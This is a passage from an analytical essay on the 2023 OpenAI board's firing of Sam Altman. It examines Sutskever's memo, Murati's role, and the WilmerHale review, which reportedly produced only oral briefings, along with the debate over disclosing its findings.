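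Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit that the other three directors, most likely through D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He responded with the 52-page memo. He sent it only to those three, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

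Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and so did many of the stories. For example, the memo claimed that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote that Altman had misreported what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. When asked why he had not contacted the people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

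He also called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience in board matters. Sutskever's criticism of the other directors calls for some caution, because he gave these answers to OpenAI's lawyer, still held a stake in the company, and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But his admissions about the memo are probably reliable, because they concern his own work and reflect badly on him. They do not show that the stories were false, and Murati has since testified under oath to the one about GPT-4 Turbo.

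The memo helps explain the silence because it connects several of the reasons. The directors told very few people so that Altman would not find out, which meant they could not check Murati's stories with the other people involved. They were left with a thick file of largely unchecked claims, mostly from one source, and publishing it would have exposed her and risked a lawsuit. A lawyer who read it that November would have had good grounds to advise silence. This is a better defence than any of the reasons alone, but it raises the question of why the directors acted before checking the claims. It also does not explain their silence about the startup fund or the other incidents they knew about firsthand.

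Sutskever also testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", which may explain the silence better than any of the reasons above. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that he expected them to cheer, which he denied. If he expected indifference, he had little reason to prepare a case for the staff. The EA Forum commenter who raised the possibility of a secret had also wondered whether the directors thought their reasons would convince people, then found out otherwise when they tried them on the staff. The commenter thought this unlikely because four people would all have had to make the same mistake. Sutskever's testimony makes it look much more likely, at least in his case.

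### What Murati knew

Evidence from the 2026 trial revised earlier accounts of what the board had told Murati, its first interim chief executive. At around 2:30 on the Monday morning, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". So they had explained their reasons to her by then, even if they had held some back on Friday. If Bloomberg's sources were right, the directors told her successor, Shear, less than they had told her.

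The texts also weaken the idea that the directors stayed quiet mainly to protect Murati. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the board had helped lead to it. Toner evidently wished Murati had told them. Murati also texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name on something, apparently the directors' Sunday memo. Perhaps the directors felt bound to keep her confidence unless she chose to speak. In that case Murati, their best witness, could stop them from using much of their strongest evidence, and they had voted without settling what she would do.

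Murati has since made the complaint herself, in recorded testimony reported by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She said she was concerned that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was at times deceptive. She said her concerns were entirely about management. But she testified, according to Robertson and colleagues, that the board had not followed a trustworthy process and "wasn't transparent" about the firing. The directors seem to have been waiting for Murati to vouch for them to the staff, while she was waiting for them to make their case.

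## The WilmerHale review and the calls to publish it

Ronan Farrow, who later investigated the affair for *The New Yorker*, said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* (2026) that the departing directors had demanded an inquiry as a condition of leaving. WilmerHale questioned directors and executives for three months, and the public received a press release of about 800 words.

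### How the review worked

The new board set up a Special Committee, chaired by Taylor and Summers, which hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the events around the firing. The review was to include management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board and any others the lawyers found. According to OpenAI, the lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with members of the old board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. They briefed the committee several times.

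Taylor and Summers had played no part in the firing, so they were better judges of it than anyone already on the board. D'Angelo, the third director, had voted for it and was effectively a witness. But Taylor and Summers got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding against him could have restarted the crisis they had been appointed to end. That doesn't prove they were biased, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond their own assurances.

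OpenAI published the summary on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board's announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", and that the directors had fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it told investors, customers and partners. They had thought that firing him would ease management problems and had not expected it to destabilise OpenAI. WilmerHale also criticised them for moving on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

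The finding about the announcement means that the directors really did fire Altman because they believed he had not been candid with them, but it does not settle whether they were right.

On the committee's recommendation, the board endorsed the rehiring and gave Altman his seat back. It also added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI promised a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

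### "Broad discretion" and "did not mandate removal"

The summary has one sentence on WilmerHale's judgment of the firing itself. WilmerHale found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman", but that "his conduct did not mandate removal".

An American board can normally dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in him, and courts rarely second-guess directors who acted in good faith. Acting "within its broad discretion" therefore means that the board was allowed to fire Altman, and "did not mandate removal" means that it was not obliged to. Almost every real decision about a chief executive is left to the board's judgment, and very little obliges a board to fire anyone. A court order banning the person from running a company would require it, and so might a crime so serious that the directors would breach their own duties by keeping him.

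Suppose one chief executive always tells the board the truth but gets on badly with it, and another misleads it several times about safety reviews. The board may fire either one, and in most circumstances it may keep either one. WilmerHale could have written the same sentence about both, so readers cannot tell from it whether Altman misled the board.

One reader on the EA Forum asked whether "not mandated" meant "not justified" or only "not required". Another was fairly sure that WilmerHale had chosen the word carefully and concluded that it "says very little indeed".

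Some press coverage described the review's findings more loosely. The Japan Times (2024) kept the qualification, reporting that the review had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have mandated his firing. But Mandaro, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman and Adds Three Other Directors*, reported the board as saying that the investigation had "exonerated" him. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, wrote that the review had found the board should not have fired Altman, which is not in the summary. Gerut did note the main omission, which was that OpenAI had not explained where the loss of trust came from.

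### Gwern's forecasts and the complaints about the inquiry

Shortly before the announcement, Gwern predicted on LessWrong that the review would exonerate Altman. Gwern gave an 85% chance that OpenAI would not release the full report and a 60% chance that Altman would be on the new board. Gwern was less sure about the board seat because Altman would want the vindication but might not dare to do something that would look like such a blatant grab for power. Altman rejoined the board almost immediately, and OpenAI did not release the full report. Gwern also gave a 90% chance that Sutskever would leave or lose influence by the end of the year, and a 75% chance that Murati would. Both left in 2024.

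A handful of correct forecasts is not much of a track record, and Gwern had some inside information, having heard that the inquiry covered only the firing and that the investigators were not offering confidentiality. Gwern also assumed that a full written report existed.

After reading the summary, Gwern called the review "a whitewash from the beginning". Gwern argued that reading 30,000 documents is easy when lawyers can search Slack and email by keyword, and that "dozens" of interviews would barely cover the main participants. Nothing suggested that the lawyers had looked into Altman's chip venture, his broken promises or the complaints about Brockman.

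Reviewing 30,000 documents in 91 days means reading about 330 a day, which is manageable for a team of lawyers, so the figures are little evidence that the review was either thorough or careless. In judging its scope, Gwern relied on the sentence about the events of 17 November and passed over the one saying that WilmerHale had also examined additional issues it had identified itself. OpenAI did not name those issues, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the review was.

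The complaint about confidentiality is more serious. In *OpenAI the board expands* (2024), Zvi quoted a *Washington Post* report in which someone WilmerHale had interviewed said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. He thought this showed little interest in finding wrongdoing by Altman, and he titled that part of his post "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real". He softened this view slightly after Gwern persuaded him that even a "mostly fake" inquiry had been dangerous for Altman, because the lawyers might still have found something damning.

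Gwern and the *Post* may have been relying on the same person. There is also an ordinary explanation, which is that lawyers hired for an internal inquiry work for the company. They usually warn witnesses of this, and they cannot promise witnesses that they won't tell the company what they hear. But WilmerHale and the committee could have agreed that the lawyers would pass on complaints without names. If they did not, an employee who was afraid of Altman had good reason to say as little as possible, and the lawyers would have underestimated the problem without doing anything improper.

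### Did WilmerHale find that Altman lied?

The summary became important again in May 2024, when Toner said on a podcast that Altman had lied to the board and Taylor cited the review in response. A LessWrong commenter guessed that lying to the board would mandate removal. If so, WilmerHale's finding that nothing mandated removal suggested that it had found no evidence of lies. The commenter added that Toner and McCauley had published no proof of "outright lies", and that whatever they had shown privately during the crisis had not convinced the people who mattered.

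The inference is valid if the guess is right, but the guess is probably wrong. Zvi would accept something like it as a moral standard, because he thinks a board absolutely has to fire a chief executive who lies to directors to change the board's membership. But a law firm that writes "mandate" is more likely to mean a legal obligation, and lying to directors does not usually create one. Some of the conduct was also hard to classify. The same commenter quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that the directors had compared notes and concluded that Altman had left one of them with a misleading impression of what another thought about Toner. A cautious lawyer might decline to call that either a lie or honest.

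Marcus drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same text in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* (2024). He argued that Altman's actions must have played at least some part in the breakdown in trust, because OpenAI had acknowledged the breakdown and had not said that the old board imagined the reasons for it. His conclusion also goes beyond the text, since trust can break down through misunderstanding.

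Still, OpenAI's omission is some evidence about what the review found. Altman had wanted a statement clearing him of wrongdoing since November 2023. If WilmerHale had concluded that he never misled the board, he and the company would have had strong reason to publish that, and it would have taken one line. It is more likely that the lawyers found some misleading conduct or reached no conclusion about his honesty. But the omission is little more than a reason for suspicion, because the committee may also have wanted to avoid publicly saying that the old directors were wrong.

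Zvi wanted to take WilmerHale's conclusion literally. He called it "technically correct, the best kind of correct", and told anyone who wanted to infer more from it, "let's see the report, then". He pointed out that the causes WilmerHale had ruled out did not include Toner's central charge, that Altman had been dishonest with the board.

### Taylor and Summers defend the review

Taylor and Summers made their fullest defence in *The Economist*, in reply to an article there by Toner and McCauley. They wrote that their first step as directors had been to commission an outside review, and that they had carefully considered the "ample input" both women gave it. They said the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. They also said the review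 had already "thoroughly examined" the issues Toner was raising.

This argument is partly persuasive. New directors who inherit a bitter dispute should bring in outsiders and hear from both sides, as Taylor and Summers did. They had also seen more of the evidence than any of their critics on LessWrong.

But Taylor and Summers's claim about safety is stronger than the finding they quoted to support it. WilmerHale found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, but the summary does not address whether anything in Altman's safety record justified replacing him. Marcus complained that Taylor and Summers were answering an accusation nobody had made, since the old board's stated reason was candour, and that they never mentioned the breakdown in trust that OpenAI had reported on its own website. A LessWrong commenter thought their good experience of Altman was weak evidence,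 because he would naturally be open with new directors at first and the question was how he had treated the old ones. The commenter would have preferred them to give their own opinion of Altman's character instead of leaving that to the lawyers.

### Who has asked for publication, and the case against it

Toner objected that OpenAI had not published the full results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. Zvi asked to see the report. An EA Forum commenter said that making the original reasons for the firing public was more urgent now that Altman was back on the board. Another commenter replied that nobody would see the investigation unless someone leaked it.

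The organised campaigns have mostly made other demands. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a compilation of documented concerns about the company. Tech Oversight Project (2025) said it drew on more than 200 sources. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) says the groups wanted better governance and more ethical leadership, but does not mention a demand to publish the WilmerHale findings.

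That August more than 100 people and groups, including Toner and nine former OpenAI staff members, signed an open letter demanding transparency. Encode (2025) lists the letter's seven questions, on subjects such as profit caps, directors' financial conflicts and the nonprofit's legal control over the company. None is about the review, probably because the signatories gave priority to the restructuring, which OpenAI was still negotiating and outsiders might influence. The review had been over for more than a year.

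The case against publication is mostly legal. American law protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers. OpenAI, as the client, could waive this protection, but a company that publishes its lawyers' findings may then have to give related papers to its opponents in court. That was a real risk in March 2024, when OpenAI faced a new lawsuit from Musk and an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, into whether it had misled investors. Witnesses also speak more freely when they don't expect their words to be published, and a published finding that someone lied could lead to a defamation suit.

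These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they are much less convincing as a defense of how little OpenAI released, because it could have explained the findings at greater length without naming witnesses. The risks to privacy and to OpenAI's position in court have also shrunk since the Musk litigation made much of the testimony public.

Daily Journal's *The Gates Foundation’s Epstein probe has a scope problem* makes the same demand of that foundation, calling on it to release the full text of a different WilmerHale report, with redactions for privacy, in place of a three-page summary. It also calls for disclosure of who set the limits of the inquiry and why. Farrow has compared the OpenAI review with the inquiries into Enron and WorldCom, which collapsed in accounting scandals and whose investigators published hundreds of pages. That comparison is a little unfair, since both were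 bankrupt listed companies that owed an account to public shareholders and the courts. On the other hand, OpenAI was controlled by a charity that claimed to serve all of humanity.

### The report that nobody wrote

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which found, according to Tech Brew, that the WilmerHale inquiry had never produced a written report. For the previous two years, nearly everyone in the debate had assumed that OpenAI was withholding one. In an interview about the article, Farrow said that "they kept it out of writing" and that he and Marantz had confirmed the findings were delivered only in oral briefings. He added that many legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary.

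In hindsight, OpenAI's March 2024 announcement was consistent with this. OpenAI wrote of a "review", of "findings" and of briefings to the committee, but never of a report from WilmerHale, a word that readers had introduced. Gwern's 85% forecast was therefore correct, but for a reason Gwern had not considered.

Zvi, in *OpenAI #16* (2026), quotes a passage in which many current and former employees told the two reporters they were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed. Altman replied that he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called that "an absolute, outright lie". The 2024 announcement mentions briefings only to the Special Committee, so it does not settle the dispute. Some directors said that doubts about the review's integrity could create "a need for another investigation".

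In Zvi's reading of the article, Taylor and Summers had limited the inquiry to possible crimes and were looking for a way to acquit Altman. That would explain the odd phrase about mandating removal, which makes sense if the question was whether Altman had committed a crime. Such a narrow inquiry is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a comprehensive review that covered management and governance.

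Taylor's and Summers's defence does not strictly depend on a written report. Lawyers can investigate thoroughly and deliver their conclusions orally, and clients who expect lawsuits sometimes prefer this because an opponent cannot demand a document that does not exist. But directors who join later have no report to read and must rely on the memory of colleagues who had already decided to keep Altman.

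### What OpenAI could still publish

"Release the report" is no longer a demand that OpenAI can meet. There are several other things it could release, and they differ in how much they would reveal and whom they might hurt:

- WilmerHale's instructions, and a list of the directors it briefed. These would show how narrow the inquiry was and whether Altman was right about the briefings. They would expose no witness.
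- Notes, slides or minutes from the briefings, if anyone kept them. These would be the closest thing to the missing report, but OpenAI could claim legal privilege over most of them.
- The lawyers' notes of the interviews. Firms normally keep such notes, and they would be the richest source, but they could identify people who complained about Altman, and courts protect them strongly.
- The 30,000 documents. Ordinary emails and messages do not become privileged because a lawyer has read them, and the Musk case has already brought some of the company's records into the open. Without the lawyers' analysis, though, outsiders would have to work out for themselves which ones mattered.
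- A new written account, from WilmerHale or from another firm. Its writers would be relying on older memories and would know how everything turned out, but they could answer directly whether Altman had told the board things he knew to be false.

The instructions and the list of briefings would be the easiest for OpenAI to publish. A new account would be the most useful, though it might disappoint anyone hoping for a revelation. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that the reporting had turned up no smoking gun either. An honest report would probably have been a long list of disputed incidents, noting which ones the lawyers believed.
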